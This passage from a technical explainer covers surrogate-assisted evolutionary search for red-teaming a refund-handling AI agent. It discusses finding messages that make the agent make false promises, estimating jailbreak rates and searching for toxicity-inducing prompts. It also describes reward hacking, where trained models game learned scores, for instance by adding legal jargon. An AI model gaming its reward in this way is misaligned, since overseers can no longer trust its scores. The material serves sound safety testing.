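| Upper confidence bound, κ = 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.40 | Safe |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | Uncertain |
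| Expected improvement | 0.032 | 0.040 | Uncertain |

For the safe trial, z = 0.4 and the expected improvement is 0.02 × 0.655 + 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.032. For the uncertain trial, z = −0.5 and the expected improvement is −0.10 × 0.309 + 0.20 × 0.352 = 0.040. The uncertain trial has the higher expected improvement because it could beat the best score by much more, although its chance of beating it is only 31%, compared with 66% for the safe trial. If the best score were 0.35 instead, the safe trial would have the higher expected improvement, at 0.072 compared with 0.057.

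Noise makes it harder to define the best result so far, which expected improvement uses as its baseline. With a yes-or-no judge, the first failure scores 1, and no later trial can score higher. Expected improvement would then mostly reward uncertainty. The tester can avoid this by using the highest predicted risk among the tested messages as the baseline, instead of the highest raw score.

Nishihara, Jin and Nakata (2026), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models*, compared the rules within a DE search called EPOS. They used ten test functions, each with 30, 50 and 100 variables, which gave 30 cases. After 200 evaluations, ranking by prediction alone was significantly better than the confidence bound in four cases, worse in two and no different in 24. After 800 evaluations, it was better in three cases and worse in nine. They conclude that using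 uncertainty helps the search avoid settling too early. Expected improvement was no different from the confidence bound in 26 of the 30 cases after 200 evaluations.

The refund tester has 200 runs before confirmation, so the choice of rule may matter little. However, these functions had no noise, and a surrogate trained on noisy scores is more likely to miss a risky region. A reasonable compromise is to choose six trials by predicted risk and two by an upper confidence bound with a large κ. Some of the earlier designs that Nishihara and colleagues review also evaluate both the candidate with the best predicted score and the most uncertain one.

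Any rule that uses σ depends on the surrogate estimating σ well. Hao and colleagues give a one-variable example in which a random forest greatly overestimated its uncertainty in one region. Expected improvement then chose a point far from the optimum, and evaluating that point did little to reduce the uncertainty.

When eight trials are chosen at once, the top eight may be nearly identical. A common remedy is to choose one, recalculate σ as if its result were already known, and choose the next. This works less well when scores are noisy. Suppose two near-duplicates each have a prediction of 0.30 and σ = 0.20, and their prediction errors have a correlation of 0.95. One yes-or-no run of the first would reduce σ for the second only to about 0.185. With κ = 1, the second would still score 0.485, ahead of the safe trial's 0.47. Taking at most one trial per parent helps, and so does requiring a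 minimum distance between the chosen trials.

### How published designs use the surrogate

Surrogate-assisted searches differ in how many candidates they evaluate per generation. Evaluating one at a time allows retraining after every result but is slow. If an agent run took ten minutes, 160 runs in sequence would take almost 27 hours, while 20 batches of eight would take a little over three. Evaluating as many candidates as there are parents keeps the population changing but uses up the budget in a few generations. The refund loop evaluates a number between these two.

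**Gaussian process and DE.** Liu, Zhang and Gielen introduced GPEME in 2014. In each iteration, it uses DE to generate candidates around the best ones found so far, ranks them with a GP and a lower confidence bound, and evaluates only the top one. According to Xie and colleagues, it first compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions when there are more than 50 variables. The refund loop is essentially this design with larger batches and a different rule for replacing parents.

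**Preselection by classifier.** In *Preselection via Classification* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the search makes several candidates for each parent, and a classifier labels each one promising or unpromising according to the three most similar candidates in the training data. The search then evaluates one promising candidate per parent, chosen at random. If none looks promising, it chooses from all of them. This improves the candidates but doesn't reduce the number of evaluations per generation. The experiments used 20,000 to 100,000 evaluations.

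Evidence from smaller budgets is less encouraging. Hao and colleagues compared nine methods, including a DE method with a similar classifier, on 15 functions with 500 evaluations each. The DE method had the worst average rank with 20 variables and the fourth best with 50. Zhang and colleagues also try to train on equal numbers of good and bad examples. A refund tester who has found few failures could not supply such a balanced set.

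Ren and colleagues build on ESAO, an earlier method that alternates between a global and a local surrogate. The global surrogate learns from every evaluated candidate and screens DE's trials across the whole space. Its errors can be useful if they smooth over small peaks that would otherwise trap the search. The local surrogate learns only from the best candidates. DE searches for the local surrogate's highest point, and the program evaluates that point. The search switches surrogates whenever the current one fails to produce a new best candidate.

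Ren and colleagues improved the local surrogate by averaging models trained on random low-dimensional projections of the data. They tested it on six functions with 100 variables and 1,000 evaluations. On a simple bowl-shaped function, the share of local searches that found an improvement rose from 7.3% to 26.1%. On the two most complicated functions, it stayed between 1.9% and 3.5% with either version. A refund tester could fit a local surrogate late in the search, but with only 200 noisy scores, many of the best 30 would have scored well by luck.

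**GPSAF.** Blank and Deb (2022), in *GPSAF*, designed a framework that can add a surrogate to almost any population-based search, including DE. It works as follows:

1. DE proposes a set of trials. GPSAF generates several alternative sets and replaces a trial whenever an alternative has a better prediction.
2. A copy of DE runs for several generations using only predictions. GPSAF groups the candidates from this simulated search around the nearest trial from the first step.
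3. A knockout tournament picks one candidate from each group. Before each comparison, GPSAF adds random noise to the predictions, based on the size of the surrogate's past errors.
4. Each winner has some chance of replacing the trial at the centre of its group. The program then evaluates the resulting set and returns the real scores to the original DE.

The noise reduces an inaccurate surrogate's influence on the search. Suppose two candidates have predicted risks of 0.40 and 0.30. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the first candidate ranks higher about 92% of the time. At 0.25, it ranks higher only about 61% of the time.

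Blank and Deb tested GPSAF with budgets of 300 evaluations or fewer, close to the refund tester's, and found it competitive with other surrogate-assisted methods. The tester can also reduce the surrogate's influence or switch it off, which makes it easy to start with the first step alone and add the simulated generations only if the surrogate ranks messages well.

**Combining surrogates.** EPOS builds 110 radial basis function networks in each generation and looks for those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. It averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as σ. Nishihara and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on the same 30 cases, using 1,000 evaluations. EPOS was significantly better in 251 of the 300 comparisons and worse in 24.

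With 30 or 50 variables, the full method outperformed a single surrogate only later in the search. After 200 evaluations, a version that used only the most accurate network was significantly better than the full method in 11 of 20 cases and worse in none. After 1,000 evaluations, the single-network version was better in one case and worse in nine. With 100 variables, the full method was already ahead after 200 evaluations.

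In Xie and colleagues' system, one language model chooses among eight pairs of surrogate and selection rule during the search, and another scores the results of each choice. They tested it on 20 functions with 1,000 evaluations. They compared it with AutoSAEA, which makes similar choices with a bandit algorithm (a method that shifts effort towards options that have worked well). With ten variables, Xie and colleagues' system was significantly better on eight functions and worse on four. With 30 variables, it was better on six and worse on three. The overall difference was not significant in either case.

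A system that chooses between surrogates has to spend evaluations finding out which ones work. With eight pairs and 160 search runs, each pair would get only 20 runs on average, and the scores would be noisy. The refund tester is probably better off with one surrogate and one selection rule, chosen before the search starts.

### What engineering benchmarks show

Most of these results come from mathematical functions that take almost no time to compute. *Performance Comparison of Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms on Computational Fluid Dynamics Problems* (Kůdela and Dobrovský, 2024) tested 11 methods on two engineering tasks in which each evaluation requires a simulation of about 30 seconds.

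The first task was to shape the wall of a channel, described by ten numbers, so that the flow lost as little energy as possible. The second was to arrange metal plates in a system that distributes gas before solid particles are removed from it. The system had 49 slots with eight options each, or about 10⁴⁴ combinations. Every method had 1,000 evaluations and 24 attempts at each task. The table gives average results for six of the methods, and lower is better.

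| Search | Main search method | Channel shape | Gas distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSADE | DE | 0.0824 | 1.01 |
| ESA | DE | 0.0823 | 1.01 |
| IKAEA | DE | 0.0828 | 0.974 |
| TS-DDEO | DE and particle swarm | 0.0829 | 0.982 |
| TL-SSLPSO | Particle swarm | 0.0845 | 0.959 |
| Random search | None | 0.0926 | 1.16 |

Four of the methods that use DE improved on random search by about 11% on the channel and 13% to 16% on gas distribution. They were the only methods that did not differ significantly from the best on either task after 1,000 evaluations. They were also among the newest, so other improvements may explain their success as much as DE does. BiS-SAHA, another recent method that uses DE, did significantly worse than the best method on the channel.

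Gas distribution is more like choosing words, because its options are separate categories. TL-SSLPSO, which doesn't use DE, was significantly better than every other method on this task after 500 evaluations. Several methods, including LSADE and IKAEA, got stuck on poor solutions. Kůdela and Dobrovský suggest that searches designed for continuous numbers struggle with discrete choices.

Hao and colleagues' results also give the refund tester a reason to consider Bayesian optimisation. With 20 variables, HEBO, an advanced version, had an average rank of 1.67 among the nine methods, while their surrogate-assisted DE had 5.13. With 50 variables, their DE ranked better, 4.26 to 6.67, but HEBO was using a random forest instead of a GP to save computing time. The refund tester has only three features, which is much closer to the 20-variable case.

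Success in engineering may not carry over to prompts. A simulation normally gives the same score each time for the same design, a slightly better channel usually gets a slightly better score, and the numbers describe the channel's shape directly. The refund tester's scores are noisy and many may be zero, and a decoder has to turn the numbers into a message. The refund tester also has only 200 evaluations before confirmation, while most of these engineering searches had 500 to 1,000.

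The effect of noise is especially hard to judge from these benchmarks because only one of the 15 functions in Hao and colleagues' comparison was noisy. Their DE method ranked eighth out of nine on the 20-variable version of that function, but one function is too little evidence to attribute the low ranking to noise.

### Keeping the search from gathering on one kind of failure

The loop tends to concentrate on the first failure it finds. Suppose urgent, vague messages have a true risk of 0.5, while messages that misquote the refund policy have a true risk of 0.7 but are harder to find. If the first 40 runs find failures only among the urgent messages, the surrogate will predict high risks near them and the tester will run more prompts like them. More parents will then come from that region, and DE will produce more trials there.

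A moderate allowance for uncertainty may not break this cycle. If the surrogate predicts the average risk of 0.15 for an untested region, with σ = 0.2, the upper confidence bound with κ = 1 is 0.35. A well-tested urgent message still ranks higher because its predicted risk is about 0.5, with almost no uncertainty. The untested region would rank above the message only if κ exceeded 1.75.

Niches prevent this by dividing the population into groups and making candidates compete mainly within their own group. A weak member of a new group can then survive long enough to improve. ToxSearch-S applies the idea to prompts that make language models produce toxic text. It groups prompts into "species" by the similarity of their embeddings and updates the groups as new prompts arrive.

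*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) compared ToxSearch-S with the original ToxSearch, which had no species, over five runs of 50 generations each. The ten most toxic results had a median score of 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The paper gives two figures for the highest score with species, 0.73 and 1.0, so the medians are safer to compare.

ToxSearch-S did less well in later tests that gave each method the same budget. The highest toxicity it reached was only competitive with that of the original and of RainbowPlus, another search designed to find varied attacks. RainbowPlus covered a wider range of meanings, while ToxSearch-S found more clusters of highly toxic prompts. Niches therefore seem more reliable for finding several kinds of failure than for finding more severe failures.

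For the refund agent, embeddings might group messages by product, putting those about kettles in one niche and those about coats in another, even if the agent fails for the same reason in both. Grouping by the written features would suit the tester's purpose better. One niche could hold messages that rely on urgency and another those that rely on the policy.

Small niches also limit the number of different mutants DE can produce. If the tester splits 20 members into four niches of five and draws a, b and c only from the parent's own niche, each parent has only 24 possible mutants, as in a population of five. Drawing a from the parent's niche but b and c from the whole population raises this to 4 × 18 × 17 = 1,224. However, differences between members of distant niches can be large, so more of the trials will land outside their parent's niche.

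Each niche also needs its own share of the runs. Four niches would get two runs each per generation, or 40 each over the whole search, which is very few to refine a message with when every score is noisy. Two niches of ten members would get 80 each. The tester could start with two and merge them if one still shows no sign of failure after ten generations. By then that niche would have had 40 runs, which would give an 87% chance of at least one failure if its messages fail 5% of the time.

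## Why predictions fail as the search moves away from its data

At the start of generation 15, the refund tester has 152 scores for training the surrogate. The first 40 came from messages that the tester spread across the whole range of each feature. The other 112 came from messages that the tester chose using the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate's accuracy on the first 40 messages is therefore a poor guide to how well it will rank the next 200 trials.

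Choosing the trials with the highest predictions favours those that the surrogate overrates. The search also drifts towards messages unlike most of the first sample. Some of these messages may trigger a rule in the agent, or a mistake by the judge, that no earlier message triggered.

### Choosing high predictions also chooses errors

Even a surrogate whose errors average zero will usually overestimate the risk of the trial it ranks first. Suppose n trials have the same true risk, and each prediction equals that risk plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The predictions differ only in their errors, so the trial with the largest error ranks first.

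The largest error is below t only if all n errors are, which has probability Φ(t/0.1)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The largest error averages about 0.15 for 10 trials and 0.27 for 200. This average can't exceed 0.1 × √(2 ln n), or 0.33 for 200 trials, so it grows slowly as n rises.

If all 200 trials in a generation had a true risk of 0.15, the surrogate would predict about 0.42 for the top one. The eight highest predictions would average about 0.36, but the judge's scores for those eight messages would average 0.15. This overestimate is smaller when the surrogate's errors are correlated, as they usually are for similar messages. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the surrogate would overestimate the risk of its top choice by about 0.09.

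In practice, true risks differ, so a high prediction reflects both real risk and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two when both follow bell curves and the errors average zero:

expected true risk = m + (p − m) × V / (V + E)

Here p is the prediction, m is the average risk of the trials, V is the variance of their true risks and E is the variance of the errors. Early in the search, m might be 0.15 and the true risks might have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, V/(V + E) is 0.8, and a trial with a prediction of 0.60 has an expected true risk of 0.51. Later, the population may have gathered around messages whose true risks average 0.40, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. With the same errors, V/(V + E) falls to 0.2, and a trial with a prediction of 0.60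 has an expected true risk of 0.44.

Under these assumptions, selection makes the surrogate look too optimistic and reduces the benefit of screening, but a higher prediction still means a higher expected risk. A GP with the right settings already pulls its predictions towards the average by the correct amount, so applying the formula to them as well would overcorrect. But a GP set up from only a few noisy scores may pull them too little or too much.

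### The search changes what the surrogate has to predict

Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs in use have a different distribution from its training inputs, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. This would happen if a surrogate were trained on messages about kettles and the tester then switched to messages about coats.

The refund search creates a more troublesome form, because past predictions help to choose the new messages. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. They studied protein design, in which a model predicts how well new proteins will work and an optimiser uses the predictions to propose more. Their definition has three steps:

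1. The training inputs come from one distribution, and each receives a measured outcome.
2. Those inputs and outcomes determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The next input comes from the new distribution, and its outcome follows the same rule as before.

Feedback makes the new inputs depend on the training data, including its random errors, whereas in ordinary covariate shift they are independent of it. Suppose two very different refund messages each have a true risk of 0.1, and only one happens to fail when the tester runs it. The surrogate will predict higher risk near that message, so the search will produce more like it. Unlike inputs that change because of a switch from kettles to coats, these new messages will tend to come from places where the surrogate's predictions are too high.

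Further runs can correct an overestimate, because the tester soon sees that the messages mostly score 0, but an underestimate can last for the whole search. If a risky message happens to score 0 on its first run, the surrogate may give low predictions to everything similar, and the tester may never run another message of that kind. The tester can look for such cases with audit runs, which test randomly chosen rejects.

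The search can drift further from its data when there are more features. With 40 messages scattered across three features, a random trial is typically about 0.2 from the nearest tested message, compared with about 0.8 for ten features. For a GP with a length scale of 0.3, this reduces the similarity between the trial and that message from 0.80 to 0.03, so a typical trial with ten features has almost no useful neighbours. In the three-feature example, unfamiliar wording is a bigger concern than unfamiliar feature values.

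Convergence also makes ranking harder, even if the surrogate's errors stay the same size. With errors of 0.1 and true risks that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the surrogate would order about 85% of random pairs correctly. If that standard deviation fell to 0.05, it would order only about 65% correctly. The surrogate may therefore rank the similar messages of generation 15 poorly even if it did well on the varied first sample.

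### New messages can follow different rules

Fannjiang and colleagues assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes never changes. This is reasonable for a protein, whose properties depend on nature, and for the exact text of a refund message, as long as nobody updates the agent or the judge during the search. The relation between the three written features and the risk is less stable, because the same feature values can produce many different texts.

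Suppose urgent messages in the first sample describe a late parcel, and the agent often gives in to them. Later, the writing model starts to express urgency as a threat of legal action. The agent has a rule to pass legal threats to staff, so it promises nothing. Urgency now lowers the risk, although neither the agent nor the meaning of the urgency scale has changed. A surrogate that reads only the features can't detect the change, and even one that reads the text has no example of a legal threat to learn from.

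The search can also go wrong when the surrogate predicts scores accurately, if the judge's scores are themselves wrong. Suppose very detailed messages draw long explanations that the judge can mistake for promises. The surrogate will correctly learn that detail raises the score, and the search will produce more and more false alarms.

A relation can also fail because it holds only over a limited range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to give longer answers higher scores because they tend to be better in its training data. Beyond a certain point, extra length no longer improves an answer, but the model still raises the score.

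### What different surrogates predict far from their data

Suppose the tester has precisely measured the risk of two messages that differ only in urgency. One has an urgency of 0.2 and a risk of 0.10, and the other has an urgency of 0.4 and a risk of 0.30. A new message has an urgency of 1.0 but a true risk of only 0.05, because the agent passes very urgent customers to staff. The table compares what several surrogates could predict for the new message.

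| Surrogate | Predicted risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GP, length scale 0.2 | 0.20 | Same as with no data |
| GP, length scale 1 | 0.75 | 29% of its value with no data |
| Radial basis functions, bell-shaped bumps | Near 0 | None given |
| Radial basis functions, cubic bumps with a linear trend | 0.90 | None given |
| Neural ensemble that continues the slope | 0.90 | Small if its members agree |

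With the short length scale, the GP treats the new message as unlike either tested one, and its prediction returns to their average. With the long one, it treats the new message as similar to both and largely continues the upward slope, which gives a wrong prediction with low uncertainty. A GP's uncertainty is therefore high far from its data only if its length scale is short relative to that distance.

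A Gaussian process's predictions far from its data also depend on its formula for the average. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) describes the Gaussian process, called kriging in engineering, as a global model plus a local correction. The correction disappears far from the data, so the prediction returns to a constant if the global model is constant, but continues to rise or fall if the global model slopes.

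A radial basis function network's predictions far from its data depend on the shape of its basis functions. Bell-shaped functions fade to zero, so without an added constant the network predicts almost no risk in unfamiliar regions, and the search avoids them. Cubic functions with a linear trend can extend a slope across the whole space. Many neural networks also extrapolate linearly beyond their training data, and several networks with the same slope will make the same wrong prediction.

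The surrogate's reported uncertainty gives only limited protection. Fannjiang and colleagues note that it is unclear what a GP's variance guarantees in practice, and that the spread of an ensemble's predictions has no formal guarantee. They warn that an optimiser can enter regions where predictions look desirable but are untrustworthy.

### False peaks and useful errors

A prediction of 0.90 where the true risk is 0.05 can create a false optimum, which Jin defines as an optimum of the approximate model that isn't an optimum of the original function. A search that uses only the model is very likely to converge on one. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) observed this in experiments on two benchmark problems. To prevent it, they used the original function to evaluate some candidates in every generation, or all candidates in some generations.

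In the refund loop, a false peak can use up $32 of runs in one generation, but it can't fill the population, because only a trial with a measured score can replace a parent. Once the tester has retrained the surrogate on the low scores, the peak should shrink, though a prompt that scores 1 by chance could make the peak last another generation or two.

A surrogate's errors can also help the search. For example, a smooth global surrogate can hide small peaks where the search would otherwise get stuck. Jin notes that this works only if smoothing leaves the highest peak in the right place, which is generally hard to achieve. Nishihara and colleagues, whose EPOS method combines smoother and rougher surrogates, argue that the surrogate with the smallest error often fails to improve the search.

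Hanawa and colleagues used their artificial surrogate with adjustable accuracy to test another way error might help. When only measured candidates could replace their parents, higher accuracy always helped. They then let the population evolve for 30 generations on predictions alone before evaluating the best candidate. Perfect accuracy gave the best result on only one of the six 30-variable functions, although most differences among accuracies of 80% or more were not significant. They suggest that occasional mistakes preserved variety by keeping worse candidates in the population.

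At accuracies between 60% and 90%, evolving on predictions also did at least as well as replacing parents only on measured scores, which is a reason to doubt the refund loop's cautious policy. However, Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial surrogate was equally accurate everywhere. A real surrogate would probably become less accurate during 30 generations without a test, and at 50% accuracy, evolving on predictions usually did worse than using no surrogate. The cautious policy is therefore safer for a tester who can't measure accuracy precisely.

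### Evidence from reward models

Studies of reward models provide the best measurements of what happens when a search optimises a learned score. A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and developers train language models to produce responses that it scores highly. Like a surrogate, it predicts the results of evaluations so that fewer of them have to be run.

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate it and then optimised responses against those imitations. One method generated n responses and kept the one with the highest predicted score, which resembles prescreening. The predicted score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

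R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the original ones. The constants α and β depend on the imitation model, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

They attribute most of the fall to drift, because selection of errors alone should only have slowed the rise. Larger imitation models and more training data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models did little better than chance. The refund tester's first 40 scores provide at most 780 comparisons. This is a reason not to train a text-reading surrogate from scratch, but it is much weaker evidence about a GP with three features.

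Later studies show that the curve can take different shapes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models to satisfy written lists of criteria and tested them on separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 because the model learned to add citations and legal jargon, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout.

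A fall isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that if a score is too high by the same amount for every output, it still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors are largest for the outputs that the search favours. The same paper describes a prompt-optimisation case where a changed prompt raised one measure of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

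The amount of training data limits the possible gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare the problem to choosing the best of many independent, normally distributed values from noisy comparisons. Their theory predicts that the gain grows roughly with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the optimised responses can move from the original ones. If K is large, only more data can help, and its benefit grows very slowly.

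They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so that test couldn't separate the two. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. By this formula, the refund tester's possible gain would rise by only about 22% if its data grew from 780 comparisons to 19,900, the number of pairs among 200 scores. But the theory assumes the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of the results. The refund tester uses earlier scores to choose most runs, which may make each one more useful.

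Most of these experiments kept the learned score fixed, whereas the refund tester retrains the surrogate after every generation. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining k times during reinforcement learning would add an amount proportional to ln k if their formula continued to hold. This gain would come from reducing the effects of drift, as retraining would not reduce the selection of errors. Going from 10 rounds to 20 would raise ln k only from 2.3 to 3.0. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

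The surrogate's mistakes therefore mislead the refund search for less time than we would expect from these curves. The judge is more like a fixed reward model because it stays the same throughout the search. Gao and colleagues could not measure the harm from a judge's mistakes because they treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

### Scoring rules on new kinds of data

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule that recognises failures in one setting still works in another. Their system estimates how often rare failures occur. It turns each input or response into a list of numbers, then scores how close that list is to known failures using a simple formula called a ruler.

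The first experiment compared 13 rulers on altered images of handwritten digits. The most accurate ruler used the direction from normal examples to failures, rotated by 90 degrees. The second experiment applied six types of ruler to a language model's responses to jailbreak attempts, with each response represented by a guard model's hidden states. The table shows how well each type separated the labelled examples, in standard deviations, and its average error in estimating the jailbreak rate.

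| Ruler | Separation | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variation | 1.51 | 2.6% |
| Direction from normal examples to failures | 1.53 | 2.8% |
| Fisher discriminant | 1.62 | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.00 | 57% |
| Logistic regression | 1.73 | 115% |
| Rotated direction, the best on images | 0.20 | 3,996% |

The measure that performed best on images performed worst on responses. Mahalanobis distance, also among the top five on images, failed because 56 of the 64 dimensions contained almost no information and the formula magnified their noise. Raising the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 left the estimate at about 0.7 of the reference value. This is another reason for a refund tester to shorten a text embedding before training a GP on it.

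Logistic regression separated the labelled examples best but produced one of the largest errors. The simulated population was almost entirely harmless, so if even a small share of the harmless responses scored highly, they could outnumber the real jailbreaks. The same can happen during prescreening. Suppose five of 200 trials are risky, and the surrogate gives high scores to all five and to 4% of the other 195. There would then be about eight harmless trials among the high scorers, along with the five risky ones, and only eight runs to divide among them. The comparison covered only six types of ruler, though, which is too few to establish how often good separation is misleading.

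Wang and colleagues also applied the best ruler from attacks that use an attacker model to revise prompts to a second style, which adds optimised strings of tokens. The ruler and its threshold carried over, but the calibration factor, which converts the share of responses above the threshold into a jailbreak rate, did not. With the old factor, the estimate was about 42% too low in a population where one user in a thousand was an attacker. After the researchers refitted the factor on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.93%. The reference rates in the first test were uncertain by about 28% on average, so errors of 2% or 3% indicate good agreement rather than exact accuracy.

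This suggests that a surrogate in the refund search might still rank new messages usefully after its predicted risks have become wrong. Choosing the highest predictions requires only the ranking, but expected improvement also depends on the size of the predictions and their uncertainty. However, the rulers had an easier task, because they scored existing responses and drew on 40,320 labelled records, whereas the surrogate has to predict the result before the agent replies. Recalibrating it is also harder, because the tester has new scores only for the trials that the surrogate ranked highest.

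## Checks and limits that keep the surrogate honest during a run

The refund tester can't avoid drift, because the search has to move beyond the first sample to find anything new. But the tester can measure how well the predictions stay accurate and limit how far the search relies on them. Most checks use little or none of the test budget, but a limit that keeps the search close to tested messages may also keep it away from failures.

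### Comparing predictions with results

Before each run, the tester stores the surrogate's prediction and its standard deviation with the message. A prediction made after retraining would be no use for this, because retraining on a score pulls the prediction towards it. Suppose the latest eight messages that the surrogate chose gave these results:

| Message | Predicted risk | Score | Prediction minus score |
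|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The average error, or bias, is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.12, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Some bias is normal because the highest predictions tend to be overestimates, and a steady bias does little harm if the tester only needs the ranking. A bias that grows from generation to generation is more worrying because it suggests that the search is moving into regions where the surrogate is less reliable.

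Kendall's rank correlation measures how well the surrogate ranks messages, as the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The eight messages form 28 pairs, of which 17 are in the right order, ten are in the wrong order and one is tied, so the correlation is 7/28 = 0.25. A surrogate that ranked at random would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 for eight messages, so 0.25 is weak evidence that the surrogate is useful. Averaging the correlation over five generations reduces that standard deviation to about 0.13.

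The surrogate is also hard to judge from the chosen messages alone, because their predictions are all high. If predictions had an ordinary correlation of 0.3 with true risk across all 200 trials, the correlation within the top 4% would be only about 0.11. A low correlation among chosen messages is therefore weak evidence against the surrogate, and the tester also needs results from messages that the surrogate ranked lower.

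### Audit runs

Running the chosen messages can reveal false alarms, where the surrogate predicted a high risk but the agent behaved safely. To look for failures that the surrogate mistakenly predicted to be low-risk, the tester also does audit runs on randomly chosen rejected messages, which would otherwise go untested.

In the refund search, one run in eight is an audit run, or one per generation and 20 in all. The audit runs cost $80 and leave 140 runs for messages that the surrogate chooses.

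Twenty audits give only a loose upper bound on the failure rate among rejected trials. If a share p of runs on rejected trials would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 audits is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 0.139, so even if no audit finds a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 14%. One failure would raise the bound to about 22%, and two to 28%. The search rejects 3,860 trials, so even with no failures in the audits, running every rejected trial once could produce about 540 failures. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 audits without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would take 299, which is more than the whole budget.

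Audits are also likely to miss a small group of risky messages. If 5% of rejected trials belong to a type that fails half the time, 20 audits have a 40% chance of finding at least one failure of that type.

Audits are still worth running because they provide a comparison for the chosen messages. If the chosen messages average 0.28 and the audits average 0.15, screening is probably helping. If both average 0.15, the surrogate is doing no better than chance. Audit scores also go into the training data, where they can correct underestimates. A single failed audit is a good reason to run a few similar messages in the next generation.

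### Warnings before a run

The tester can also look for signs that a prediction is unreliable before testing a trial. The simplest is a large distance between the trial and the nearest tested message. In the refund search this distance is typically about 0.2 at the start, so a high prediction for a trial 0.5 away is suspect.

Kůdela and Matoušek (2022), in *Combining Lipschitz and RBF Surrogate Models for High-dimensional Computationally Expensive Problems*, combine distance with the scores of tested points. Their DE method, LSADE, assumes that the score can't change faster than some rate k per unit of distance. For a search that maximises risk, each tested message then puts a ceiling on a new trial's score:

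highest possible score = lowest value of (tested score + k × distance)

Suppose k is 2. A tested message with a score of 0.1, at a distance of 0.1 from the new trial, limits the trial's score to 0.3. Another with a score of 0.6 at a distance of 0.5 gives a bound of 1.6, which does not limit the score. The ceiling is therefore 0.3, and if k is correct, a surrogate prediction of 0.7 must be too high.

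LSADE uses the corresponding bound to decide where to explore. It evaluates both the candidate with the most promising bound and the one with the best ordinary prediction. It can also evaluate the best point of a local surrogate built from its top candidates. Kůdela and Matoušek tested it on seven functions with 30 to 200 variables and found it competitive with six other methods, especially on the most complicated functions.

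Their functions had no noise, and noise makes k hard to estimate. LSADE bases k on the steepest slope between any two evaluated points. If two refund messages 0.05 apart happen to score 0 and 1, k is at least 20, and the ceiling is useless for almost every trial. The refund tester should use plain distance, or estimate k from the surrogate's smoothed predictions for tested messages.

Distance between features also can't detect a change in wording that leaves the features the same. A message that threatens legal action may have the same urgency as one about a late parcel. Measuring the distance between text embeddings as well could catch this, but it would also flag harmless changes, such as replacing a kettle with a coat.

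Ensemble disagreement can flag regions where the training data support more than one answer, but it stays low when every model extrapolates the same wrong trend. Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, train five networks on different random samples of the data to encourage disagreement, but they don't use it to decide which candidates to evaluate. Neither distance nor disagreement can detect the judge's errors.

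### Trust regions

A trust region limits the search to a box around the best candidate, where the surrogate has more data. TuRBO, which Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, adjusts the size of the box as follows:

1. Centre the box on the best result so far. If scores are noisy, use the tested point with the best prediction instead of the best raw score.
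2. Choose new candidates only from inside the box.
3. Double the length of its sides after a set number of successes in a row, and halve it after a set number of failures.
4. If the box shrinks below a minimum size, discard it and start a new one.

The box is longer in directions where the score changes slowly. If the GP's length scales are 0.2 for urgency, 0.4 for ambiguity and 0.8 for citing policy, a box with a base length of 0.4 has sides of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Its volume is the same as that of a cube with sides of 0.4.

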